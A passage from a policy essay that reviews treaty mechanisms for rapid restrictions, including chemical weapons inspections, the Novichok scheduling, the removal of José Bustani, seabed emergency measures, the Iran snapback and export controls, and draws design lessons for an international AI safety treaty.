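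The council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote to do so. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If neither sits on the council, 11 members can keep the inspection going by voting against a halt or not voting. If both sit on it, only 39 members can vote but the threshold is still 31, so nine are enough. If the convention instead required the council to approve inspections under its ordinary rule, the accuser would need 28 votes. Under a similar UN procedure, sanctions on Iran are restored unless the Security Council votes to prevent it.

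The accused state must give inspectors the access they need to establish the facts, but it can shield sensitive equipment and propose alternatives to full access. Afterwards, the council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to an inspection and, if so, whether it should pay some of the cost.

No government appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. A coalition led by the United States responded to the chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018 with airstrikes a week later. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have asked for an inspection instead. A month before the strikes, Britain had accused Russia of involvement in a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury. Russia suggested that Britain use the convention's clarification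 procedure, which requires an answer within ten days. Britain took the matter to the council but used none of the formal procedures in Article IX.

A government that is sure of its accusation may see little to gain from an inspection, because the accused government will treat a failure to find anything as proof of innocence. It may also expect a demand to inspect its own laboratories in return. The United States, China and Russia accepted the inspection rule when they joined the convention. That is encouraging for an AI agreement, but none of them has had to obey the rule.

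An AI treaty could use the same default for testing. Any party could demand that independent testers examine another party's model, and the test would go ahead unless three-quarters of the council objected within hours. This would help with a weakness of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which an institute may get close access only to models built in its own country. Governments would probably accept a compulsory test more readily than a compulsory halt. As with consultation on the WHO model, the request would have to freeze the AI model's release, and also its transfer abroad, until the test ended. A developer could still give the testers a weaker version.

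### Novichok and the chemical lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules list the chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons. A single party can block an ordinary amendment to the convention by voting against it, but *Article XV* provides a simpler procedure for changing the schedules.

Any party can propose a change. The director-general has 60 days to evaluate it, and the council must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. The recommendation becomes final unless a party objects within a further 90 days. If one does, the conference decides at its next session, by two-thirds of the members present and voting if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the director-general notifies the parties, unless the council or conference chooses another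 period. An uncontested proposal that used all the available time would take effect after about 360 days.

The parties had never changed the lists before Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury on 4 March 2018. British authorities identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. Russia denied involvement. By 12 April, laboratories working for the OPCW had confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, though the OPCW's report did not call it a Novichok. On 30 June, two people in nearby Amesbury were poisoned by the same chemical from a discarded perfume bottle they had found. One of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

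The chemical evidence was ready after 39 days, but nobody made a formal proposal for another six months. Kelle (2022), a former OPCW official, recounts in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that Guatemala raised the idea on 4 April of changing the lists, and that on 18 April Russia itself asked the director-general to draft a change. Kelle writes that those calling for action did not fully appreciate that a state party had to propose the change. An AI treaty could avoid such a delay by letting the secretariat or a scientific panel make proposals too.

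The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks on 16 October. Russia submitted a five-part proposal on 29 November, according to the official decisions in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023). Two parts covered only some of the chemicals in the joint proposal. The other three added one more Novichok, some carbamates (a different class of poison that the United States had studied as a weapon during the Cold War) and another group of suspected Novichoks.

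On 14 January 2019, the 90th day, the council recommended the joint proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not oppose it. The council rejected the Russian proposal on 25 February, largely because the secretariat had found that the proposal's fifth part did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. On 9 April, shortly before the deadline, Russia objected to the joint proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one, so both proposals went to the conference.

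Russia then suggested merging the two texts. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) report in *Updating the CWC* that the sponsors of the joint proposal refused. In September, Russia dropped the disputed fifth part. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November. The OPCW (2020) notified the parties on 10 December, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 826 days after the Salisbury attack.

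If nobody had objected, the joint proposal could have taken effect in about October 2019, so the objection delayed it by roughly eight months. Russia could not have blocked the change alone, because the conference can outvote any one party. But for an AI company that wanted to release a model, delaying a restriction by eight months would be almost as good as vetoing it. The states also had little to lose, since the OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichoks. A government would fight a restriction much harder if the model earned its leading company billions.

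The slow procedure may also have let Russia avoid inspections. In April 2018, Russia announced that it would demolish the centre at Shikhany where former Soviet scientists say Novichoks originated. Costanzi and Koblentz explain that if the demolition was complete by June 2020, Russia would not have to declare the site under the new rules. An AI agreement that gave developers a similar grace period should require them to keep their records and model weights during that period.

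The delay did less harm because the convention also bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The Salisbury attack was already illegal, and the new listing mainly added duties to declare and inspect. An AI treaty could combine a general ban on building certain capabilities with detailed lists and thresholds. The ban would cover a new danger from the first day, though somebody would still have to decide whether a particular model breached it.

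The new entries covered whole families of chemicals, which should make them harder to evade than the drug treaties' one-by-one listings. But when someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020, OPCW tests found a nerve agent that wasn't on any of the lists. Its structure combined features of several chemicals that the parties had just added.

Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the original lists because, according to Costanzi and Koblentz, they feared exposing their intelligence sources and helping others to make the agents. An AI council would face the same problem if a public restriction revealed which training method had produced a dangerous capability. It could publish the limits developers must obey and keep the technical evidence confidential, but outsiders would then find it harder to check whether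 the restriction was justified.

### The removal of José Bustani

The OPCW's first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, took office in May 1997. The member states reappointed him by acclamation in 2000, with American support, but less than two years later the United States asked him to resign.

Brugger (2002), in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*, reports that the United States accused Bustani of mismanaging the organisation's finances and of offering its inspectors for UN work in Iraq despite members' objections. It also alleged that he had threatened punitive inspections in five states that had complained to him. Bustani blamed the financial trouble on a budget that the United States had kept too small, and said that it wanted "somebody more obedient".

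Bustani and some senior Brazilian and American officials believed that Washington saw the OPCW as a potential obstacle to invading Iraq, according to the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*. Heinrich Reimann, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the session that removed Bustani, told the Sun Journal that this "could be the case" and called the removal an "unfortunate precedent".

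The United States put a no-confidence motion to the council, which rejected it on 21 March 2002. It then called a special session of the conference, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April. The two bodies' different rules for counting abstentions decided both votes.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | If two-thirds of all members must agree | If two-thirds of those voting for or against must agree |
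|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, 21 March | 17 | 5 | 18 | **Fails (28 needed)** | Passes (15 needed) |
| Conference, 22 April | 48 | 7 | 43 | Fails | **Passes (37 needed)** |

Bold entries show the rule that applied. The council's motion would have passed and the conference's would have failed if each body had used the other's rule. Only about a third of the OPCW's members voted to dismiss Bustani.

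The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that the country had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. That may explain some of the abstentions. Bustani was removed even though two other great powers, China and Russia, voted to keep him.

Bustani took the case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003, its *Judgment No. 2232* set the dismissal aside. The judges found the conference's stated reason, a lack of confidence, "extremely vague". They held that if members could dismiss a director-general at will, officials would be vulnerable to political pressure. Grave misconduct might justify removal, but only after a proper hearing before an independent and impartial body.

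The tribunal ordered the OPCW, not the United States, to pay Bustani the salary he would have earned until May 2005, plus €50,000 in moral damages. He had not asked for his job back. The ruling came 15 months after his dismissal, too late to protect his independence while he was in office.

The American campaign lasted almost three months, so a great power that used the same method against an AI director-general would probably be too late to cancel a 30-day restriction like those in the draft AI treaties. It could still punish the director-general afterwards, and an official who expected that might never impose the restriction. An official who can restrict a great power therefore needs to be independent before the first emergency.

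An AI treaty could allow early removal of its director-general only for defined misconduct that independent judges had confirmed, and could count abstentions as votes against removal. The MIRI-linked drafts apparently let the council recall a director-general without proving misconduct. A single long term would also help, since the director-general would not need support for reappointment.

Funding is harder to protect from political pressure, and the two-power draft would give its larger contributor much more leverage than the United States had over the OPCW. A reserve fund covering a year's costs would at least give the organisation time to replace withheld dues.

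These protections should still allow members to remove a director-general who abuses the office. If Bustani did threaten inspections to punish his critics, members needed a way to remove him. A hearing before independent judges within a few weeks would provide one without leaving the decision to the largest contributor.

### Emergency measures at sea

At the International Seabed Authority, the secretary-general can take temporary measures to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. These last until the council decides what to do next, up to a maximum of 90 days. Meanwhile, the Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, examines the evidence and makes recommendations. The council can then issue emergency orders, which may suspend or change a company's operations. The council also has a slower provisional power. After reviewing its exploration rules, the Authority can let the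 council apply amendments before the full membership approves them.

In November 2023, Greenpeace activists protested against Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. NORI was exploring a part of the Pacific seabed rich in metal-bearing lumps called nodules. Some activists boarded its ship, the *MV Coco*, and others surrounded it in kayaks and inflatable boats.

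NORI first complained on 25 November. The secretary-general, Michael Lodge, asked Greenpeace for its side of the story on 26 November and issued temporary measures the next day, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Immediate measures issued by the Secretary-General on 27 November 2023* (2023). He called on the protesters to stay 500 metres from the ship, and on those aboard not to interfere with its work. He also asked the Netherlands, where Greenpeace had registered its own vessel, to consider what action to take.

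The measures took only two days, but they did not end the protest. On 4 December, the day the protest ended, Lodge told the council that they had been insufficient. The International Seabed Authority's *Interim Report on the Immediate Measures of the Secretary-General of the Authority* (2024) also covers court proceedings between NORI and Greenpeace. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) reports that a court in Amsterdam ordered the activists off the ship but let them continue protesting around it. The Secretary-General could act quickly, but the national court could issue an enforceable order, and its order was narrower than his measures.

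The council first debated the measures on 22 March 2024, 116 days after Lodge issued them. If the danger had continued, the measures would still have expired almost four weeks before the debate, with no council decision to replace them. An AI treaty that relied on a council to confirm restrictions would need to require the council to meet before the initial restrictions expired.

The episode also raises the question of regulatory capture, because Lodge used a power meant to protect the sea from mining on behalf of a mining company facing a protest by environmentalists. Greenpeace criticised the claim that its kayaks threatened serious harm to the marine environment. Critics had also accused Lodge of being too close to mining companies, which he denied. The Authority's account gives a reasonable defence in this case, since people had boarded a working ship without permission and Greenpeace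 did not deny ignoring requests to keep a safe distance. The Dutch court also thought that the boarding should end. The quick response to NORI's complaint is therefore weak evidence of bias, though the 500-metre limit went further than the court did.

Three mining companies, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. and Blue Minerals Jamaica Ltd., later proposed their own emergency rule for commercial mining in their *Template for Submission of Textual Proposals During the 28th Session* (2024). They modelled it on the exploration rules but wrote that the events of 2023 had caused "disagreements, confusion and ambiguity". Their version would explicitly make temporary measures binding and cover threats to human life and equipment. It would also let the council give orders to anyone operating in the area, which could include protesters.

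Some of those changes would make the rule clearer, and a binding measure might have worked better in 2023. But AI companies could use a similarly broad power against outside researchers who test their models for dangerous flaws. An AI treaty should apply its emergency measures only to those who develop, run or distribute the models.

A newer treaty, on biodiversity in the high seas, lets all the parties adopt emergency measures between meetings. It had 75 parties by October 2025 and was due to take effect on 17 January 2026 (University of New South Wales [UNSW], 2025). Under Article 24, any party can propose an emergency measure and a scientific body can recommend one (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). The parties must reconsider the measure at their next meeting, and it expires after two years at the latest. No official or small council can act first, so the procedure is likely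 to be slow. Voting between meetings would still be useful for an AI conference that met only once a year.

### Mining licences from Washington

The Metals Company benefited from the Authority's emergency measures in 2023, but less than 18 months later it tried to bypass the Authority. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, the treaty that created the Authority. In March 2025, the company announced that its American subsidiary would apply for mining permits under a 1980 US law. President Trump issued an executive order to promote offshore mining on 24 April, as the MLAANZ's *Trump Deep Seabed Announcement Alarms ISA* (2025) reports.

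The company argued that it had cooperated with the Authority for over a decade and invested half a billion dollars, and that the United States offered a more stable and transparent route. Lodge's successor, Leticia Carvalho, replied that nobody could lawfully mine the international seabed outside the Authority's control. Nearly 40 countries, along with Russia and China, joined the objection, according to Völkerrechtsblog.

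An AI developer could do the same if a major country stayed outside the agreement. It could move its staff and model weights more easily than a mining company could move to another ore deposit, though it would still need a large data centre. The parties could discourage this by refusing to sell advanced chips to countries outside the agreement or buy AI services from developers that had moved there. Those penalties would be much less effective against the United States, which has leading developers of its own.

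Companies can also challenge the international body that regulates them. NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining went to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the international court for the law of the sea, with claims over an inquiry by the Authority. Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Responds to ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Provisional Measures Orders* (2026) reports that the chamber issued provisional orders in both cases on 18 July 2026. According to ICAS, the immediate issue was whether the Authority's conduct of the inquiry could cause the companies irreparable harm before a final judgment. The chamber did not decide whether the companies had broken any rules or whether mining should begin.

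AI developers would have strong reasons to seek similar orders against a restriction. Court review would make the trigger more legitimate, but if an order suspended a restriction for a few days, a developer could use that time to release a model irreversibly. A treaty could require judges to rule within the restriction's first period, keep the restriction in place until they did, and compensate the developer if the restriction proved unlawful.

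## Restoring UN sanctions on Iran at the request of one party

In 2015, the UN Security Council agreed that one government's complaint about Iran's nuclear programme could bring back UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Diplomats call this "snapback". France, Germany and the United Kingdom used it in 2025 over the objections of Russia and China, which still deny that the sanctions returned.

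### A veto in reverse

Snapback was part of a deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the deal and set out how the Council would lift the sanctions imposed by six earlier resolutions and how those sanctions could return.

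Any state in the deal can notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" by another. The Council must then vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. The notifying state can stop the process by reporting that the issue is resolved.

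The deal also has its own dispute procedure, which should be used first. A commission of the participants has 15 days to settle a complaint. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both then have another 15 days. The commission then has up to five days to consider the board's non-binding opinion. A complaint could therefore lead to sanctions in 65 days, unless the participants agree to extend the talks.

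A substantive Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Ordinarily, Russia or China could veto new sanctions on Iran. Under snapback, the Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a veto brings the sanctions back. *Will the Iran Plan of Action "snapback" provision have a wider impact* (Sievers and Daws, 2015) points out that one permanent member can restore sanctions that would otherwise need the agreement of all five.

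France, for example, could file a complaint and then veto the resolution that would stop the sanctions from returning. Germany has no veto, so if it filed alone, it would need a permanent member to veto the resolution or seven of the 15 members to withhold their support. The restored sanctions have no expiry date, and lifting them takes a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto.

John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, warned in 2015 that other states could use the precedent to get around the American veto. Sievers and Daws reply that any permanent member could have vetoed Resolution 2231 itself, so none can lose its veto this way without first agreeing to it. This is a good answer to Bolton, but the need for prior agreement is an obstacle to a similar AI treaty. Russia and China gave up their veto over sanctions on another country, whereas the United States and China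 would have to give up a veto over restrictions on their own companies.

### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018. On 14 August 2020, the Council rejected an American proposal to extend arms restrictions on Iran. *Pompeo's Attempt to "Snapback" UN Security Council Sanctions on Iran* (Johnson, 2020) reports that only the United States and the Dominican Republic voted for it. Six days later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council that Iran was in breach, a step that would have restored all the sanctions without needing a majority.

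The United States argued, in a document the United Nations (2020) circulated to members, that Resolution 2231 gave it a "fixed right" to start snapback. It reasoned that leaving the deal, a non-binding political arrangement, could not change a right contained in a binding resolution. The argument was serious because the resolution names the United States among the participants and has no procedure for removing a state from the list.

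Thirteen of the Council's 15 members opposed the US move. Indonesia wrote on 21 August that the United States could not use snapback "because it has withdrawn" from the deal (United Nations' *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative of Indonesia*). Indonesia held the Council's presidency that month, and its ambassador announced on 25 August that he was "not in the position to take further action", as Arab News' *UN Security Council president dismisses US sanctions move on Iran* (2020) reports. Niger, which took over in September, stood by that decision (The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020)). When the 30 days ran out, France, Germany and the United Kingdom declared the notification "incapable of having legal effect" (UK government's *Statement by the United Kingdom, France and Germany*).

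The majority's position was sensible, because a state that has left a deal has little to lose if the deal collapses and is therefore a poor judge of when to risk that. But Resolution 2231 does not say who decides whether a notification is valid, and its wording obliges the Security Council president to put a draft to a vote. The president instead treated the notification as if it had never arrived, so the United States had no resolution on sanctions relief to veto. Formally, one state can trigger snapback alone, but in practice it works only if enough others accept that the 30 days have begun.

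### Thirty days in 2025

France says Iran began breaching the deal in 2019. The three European governments opened the deal's dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, and its timetable was extended indefinitely on 4 February, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. They did not notify the Council until 28 August 2025, 51 days before Resolution 2231 and its snapback provision were due to expire.

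The governments that controlled the 30-day procedure waited more than five years to use it. They probably waited partly because Iran had said from the start that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop honouring the deal, so using snapback risked destroying the agreement they wanted to enforce. An AI trigger would be easier to use if a restriction left the rest of the treaty intact.

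The Europeans offered to extend the relief if Iran resumed cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA on 9 September. Russia called this serious progress, but France replied that Iran had still not been open about the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. Only the governments that had made the complaint could decide whether Iran had done enough for them to withdraw it.

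On 19 September, the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution was five votes short, so it would have failed even if British and French opposition had not counted as a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend Resolution 2231 by six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions were due back at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September (Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025)).

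### The dispute over whether it was valid

Russia's representative told the Council on 26 September that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Iran's foreign minister called any effort to revive the sanctions "null and void".

One of their objections concerns who may complain. Russia called the three European states "chronic violators" of the deal, and China blamed Iran's breaches on the American withdrawal and the sanctions that followed. This objection partly follows the majority's reasoning in 2020, when the United States lost the use of snapback because of its own conduct, but the Europeans had never left the deal. China, Russia and Iran sat with them on the deal's commission in September 2020, when its members confirmed that the United States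 was no longer a participant (Agence Europe's *Joint Commission confirms that United States is no longer a participant state*).

Another objection, made in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), is that the Europeans skipped the required first step, the deal's own dispute procedure. The United Kingdom answered that Resolution 2231 requires only a participant's notification. The resolution's paragraph on notifications supports the British reading, but the text of the deal, which is attached to the resolution, asks the complaining state to describe its "good-faith efforts" to exhaust the procedure. The Europeans could point to the dispute they had opened in 2020, but they had agreed to prolong those talks indefinitely, so it is debatable whether they had exhausted the procedure.

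Russia, China and Iran also maintain that everything in Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. The resolution sets that expiry date, but its next paragraph cancels the expiry if the old sanctions have already returned. Their argument therefore depends entirely on whether the September snapback was valid.

The European case looks stronger on the text, but no court or other neutral body has the job of settling the dispute, so each side acts on its own reading.

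### Sanctions without a working committee

The restored sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, stop arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles. They also revived a sanctions committee of all 15 Council members and a panel of experts to report violations, but neither has worked properly.

| Date | Question before the Council | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
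| 19 September 2025 | Keep the sanctions lifted? | 4 | 9 | 2 | Fails, so sanctions return |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend Resolution 2231 by six months? | 4 | 9 | 2 | Fails |
| 12 March 2026 | Adopt the agenda for a briefing on the committee? | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passes, because no veto applies |
| 17 September 2026 | Renew the expert panel? | 11 | 2 | 2 | Fails, because Russia and China veto it |

The committee decides by consensus and had no agreed chair in the first half of 2026. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) recounts that the United States tried to fill the gap in March, when it held the Council's presidency, but Russia and China objected to its draft report. In April they apparently rejected the UN Secretariat's candidates for the expert panel and opposed a US request to update the sanctions list. The panel therefore never had any members, and the veto in September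 ended its mandate.

Russia and China could not stop the sanctions, which returned by default. But they could block the experts who would check compliance, because appointing them needed consensus and renewing their mandate needed an ordinary resolution. An AI treaty that made restrictions take effect by default would also have to prevent objecting states from blocking its inspectors. A majority could appoint the inspectors, and their mandate could last as long as the restriction.

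According to Security Council Report, the dispute also delayed the Council's programme for March and prevented agreement on who would chair its other committees that year. A dispute among an AI agency's members over one restriction could stall its unrelated work in the same way.

Whether a government applies the sanctions now depends on which side it believes. The United Kingdom insists that they are "binding on every Member State" (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026)), and a group of Arab and Western delegations took the same position in June, according to Arab News (*Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*). Russia and China treat the sanctions as expired. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, carried an accusation that Russia supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026 in breach of the sanctions. Without the expert panel, which would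 have been the natural body to investigate, the UN has no independent account of which states comply.

One possible substitute is a monitoring team outside the Security Council. After a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States joined such a team (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026). By 1 October 2026, the United States was pushing for a new multilateral body to monitor sanctions on Iran (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). Such a team could start without Russian or Chinese consent, but both governments could easily dismiss its findings as partisan.

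It is hard to say what the sanctions have achieved. The IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and a wider war began in February 2026.

### What an AI version would need

The most useful feature of snapback to copy may be that the sanctions were already written, so nobody had to negotiate their content in September 2025. An AI treaty could start with a training limit of 10^24 FLOP and relax it to 10^25 while certain conditions held. A complaint would then restore the 10^24 limit, which every party had already accepted.

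Iran had 30 days' warning before sanctions returned. That would be far too long for an AI developer, as would the month's notice given to American drug sellers. An AI restriction should instead start when the complaint is made and last for an initial 30 days.

The treaty should also say who can complain and who decides when that is in doubt. A state could lose the right to complain on the day it gives notice of withdrawal. Otherwise, with a 12-month notice period like the book draft's, it could keep restricting others for a year while preparing to leave. The judges who hear developers' challenges could also rule on disputed complaints. In 2020, that would have given the Council an answer that did not depend on who held the presidency.

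Resolution 2231 requires only that the complaining state "believes" its complaint, which is too low a standard for halting a rival's AI industry. The Europeans had much more evidence than this standard requires. In the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, a transcript of a Council meeting in 2026, the United Kingdom cites over 60 IAEA reports on Iran's nuclear escalation. Under an AI treaty, a well-founded suspicion could be enough for a compulsory test and a short freeze on release, but a longer freeze should require a test result. If the developer's government refused access to the model, the refusal would have to count against it, since it could otherwise defeat the complaint by hiding the model.

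If one state could trigger a restriction alone, the United States and China could each halt the other's developers, and with a veto over relief, each could keep the halt in place indefinitely. Requiring both to agree would restore the veto that snapback was meant to avoid. Three states seems a reasonable minimum, with at least one from outside the others' military alliances. The 2025 complaint against Iran came from three close allies, which made it easier for Russia to describe it as Western blackmail. The restriction should also bind the complaining states' own developers, so that those states give something up by complaining, and no single state should be able to keep it in force after the first period.

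These rules would make a restriction harder to dismiss, but a great power could still refuse to recognise it. Russia and China can undermine the sanctions on Iran by trading with it. A government that rejected a restriction on its own leading AI company would have the company, the data centre and the police on its territory, so other states could do little except coordinate national controls to withhold chips and equipment.

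## Export controls: consensus, small groups and single governments

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. Governments use such controls to keep AI chips from rivals, and in June 2026 the United States used one to take two AI models offline within hours. How quickly governments can impose a control depends largely on how many of them have to agree to it.

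### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the broadest forum for controls on conventional weapons and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* traces it to COCOM, a Cold War group of 17 countries that restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. COCOM's members began negotiating a successor in November 1993. The new group formed in December 1995 and included Russia, but China is not a member.

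The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement keep common lists of what to control. They hold one plenary meeting a year and can change the lists only if all 42 agree. Adding a technology can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Even then, exporters have no new duties until their own government writes the change into law, because the lists are politically but not legally binding, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

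That second step is slow too. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries it out. BIS's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) records that the bureau added four technologies from the members' December 2021 decisions to American rules in August 2022 and further items in February 2023, delays of about eight and 14 months. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that members can also undercut one another, since one may approve a sale that another has refused to license.

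Critics often blame Russia for the lack of updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The consensus rule lets Russia block any change, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that Russia has sometimes obstructed list updates. Russia has also kept out a new member, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*. The article cites a 2023 European Parliament document that questions how well the group can work with Russia in it.

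But Russia has not stopped everything. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) mentions progress on the lists that year and attributes the lack of a plenary since 2019 to the pandemic. In December 2024, members agreed on updates covering intrusion software and network surveillance but not on quantum computers, according to a column by the Japanese company TIMEWELL. Any of the 42 members could have objected to the quantum proposal. Russia is the most likely objector because many of the others were adopting their own quantum controls at the time, but this is an inference.

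An AI agreement with the same rule would probably be too slow for an emergency even without a hostile member, because countries would have to wait for a yearly meeting and then each pass a national law.

### Matching controls without a vote

Some members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have adopted controls without waiting for consensus. France imposed national controls on quantum technology on 2 February 2024, and CSIS lists Britain, Japan and Norway among the members that have adopted similar measures on advanced technologies. Japan said it wanted to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement". Norway's reason was that a control works only if as many countries as possible introduce it, because buyers will otherwise go elsewhere.

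The United States followed on 6 September 2024 with a rule that took effect on publication (BIS, 2024). It covers quantum computers and their components, machines for making advanced chips, a transistor design for those chips, and industrial 3D printing (additive manufacturing). Morgan Lewis' *US Expands Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor Tech to Secure Industry Leadership* (2024) describes most of these items in more detail. The controls on exporting quantum items to most Wassenaar members applied 60 days after publication.

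The American rule requires a licence for every destination but exempts countries with equivalent controls. ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum* notes that the first countries to qualify were close Western European allies, Australia and Japan. For other sales, officials presume they will approve exports to allies and refuse those to countries such as China and Russia (EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies*).

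Barker, in *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing and Quantum Computing Items*, calls this a "new plurilateral control regime". As in a qualified group of parties, some states acted without the rest and no outsider could veto them, but no state could trigger controls for the others. France could not oblige the United States to act, and the American controls came 217 days after the French ones. The states had no vote, no minimum number of participants and no common procedure for ending the controls. Unlike the three governments that restored sanctions on Iran, they did not claim to bind anyone else.

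The United States also had more influence than its partners, because it decided whose controls were similar enough to qualify for the exemption. That exemption is the part most worth copying. A group of states could offer licence-free trade in AI chips to any country that adopts the same emergency restriction within, say, a week. The offer would need no treaty and would give hesitant governments a commercial reason to act quickly. It would do little to persuade China, which the American rule targets.

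### American rules that bind before anyone can comment

A single government can skip the negotiation. The export control law of 2018 allows BIS to issue an "interim final rule", which binds companies before the public has commented on it. On 15 November 2026, BIS announced a rule on remote access to AI chips, which took effect four days later. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

The rule closes a gap that let Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres elsewhere, although they could not freely buy the best American chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Data centres already exceeding that amount have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*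 (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Those five governments had no vote on the rule and can comment only after it has begun to apply to their data centres.

The bureau issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it (BIS 2026). Even within one government, the office with the legal power may not be the one that decides.

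A rule is called "interim" because consultation on it is unfinished, not because it expires. The clearest example, from September 2025, extended existing restrictions to any company at least half-owned by blacklisted firms. Cui recounts in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* that ten days later China announced controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronics makers depend on. Both governments then suspended their measures. The American suspension began in November 2025 and was due to last a year, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. In *China Suspends Export Controls on Certain Critical Minerals*, the law firm Pillsbury advised companies to prepare for the Chinese controls to return.

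A government can therefore keep a suspended restriction in reserve and trade it for something unrelated. This would be dangerous in the case of AI, since a restriction on a hazardous model might end because the other side had lowered a tariff. An expiry date would help a little, but a treaty would also need to require a technical reason to end a restriction early.

### The rule on model weights

The United States briefly had a public rule on exporting AI models themselves. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the export of certain AI models' weights. American companies and allied governments protested, mostly over the rule's wider effects on trade. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it "would have stifled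 American innovation". The weights control remained in the regulations until the rule of November 2026 removed it.

For about 18 months, the United States had a control it had promised not to use. When officials next worried about a model, in June 2026, they used a private letter instead.

### The letter to Anthropic

American officials can tell a company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. These notices, known as "is-informed" letters, have mostly concerned sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received them as recently as 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that such letters often precede broader public rules.

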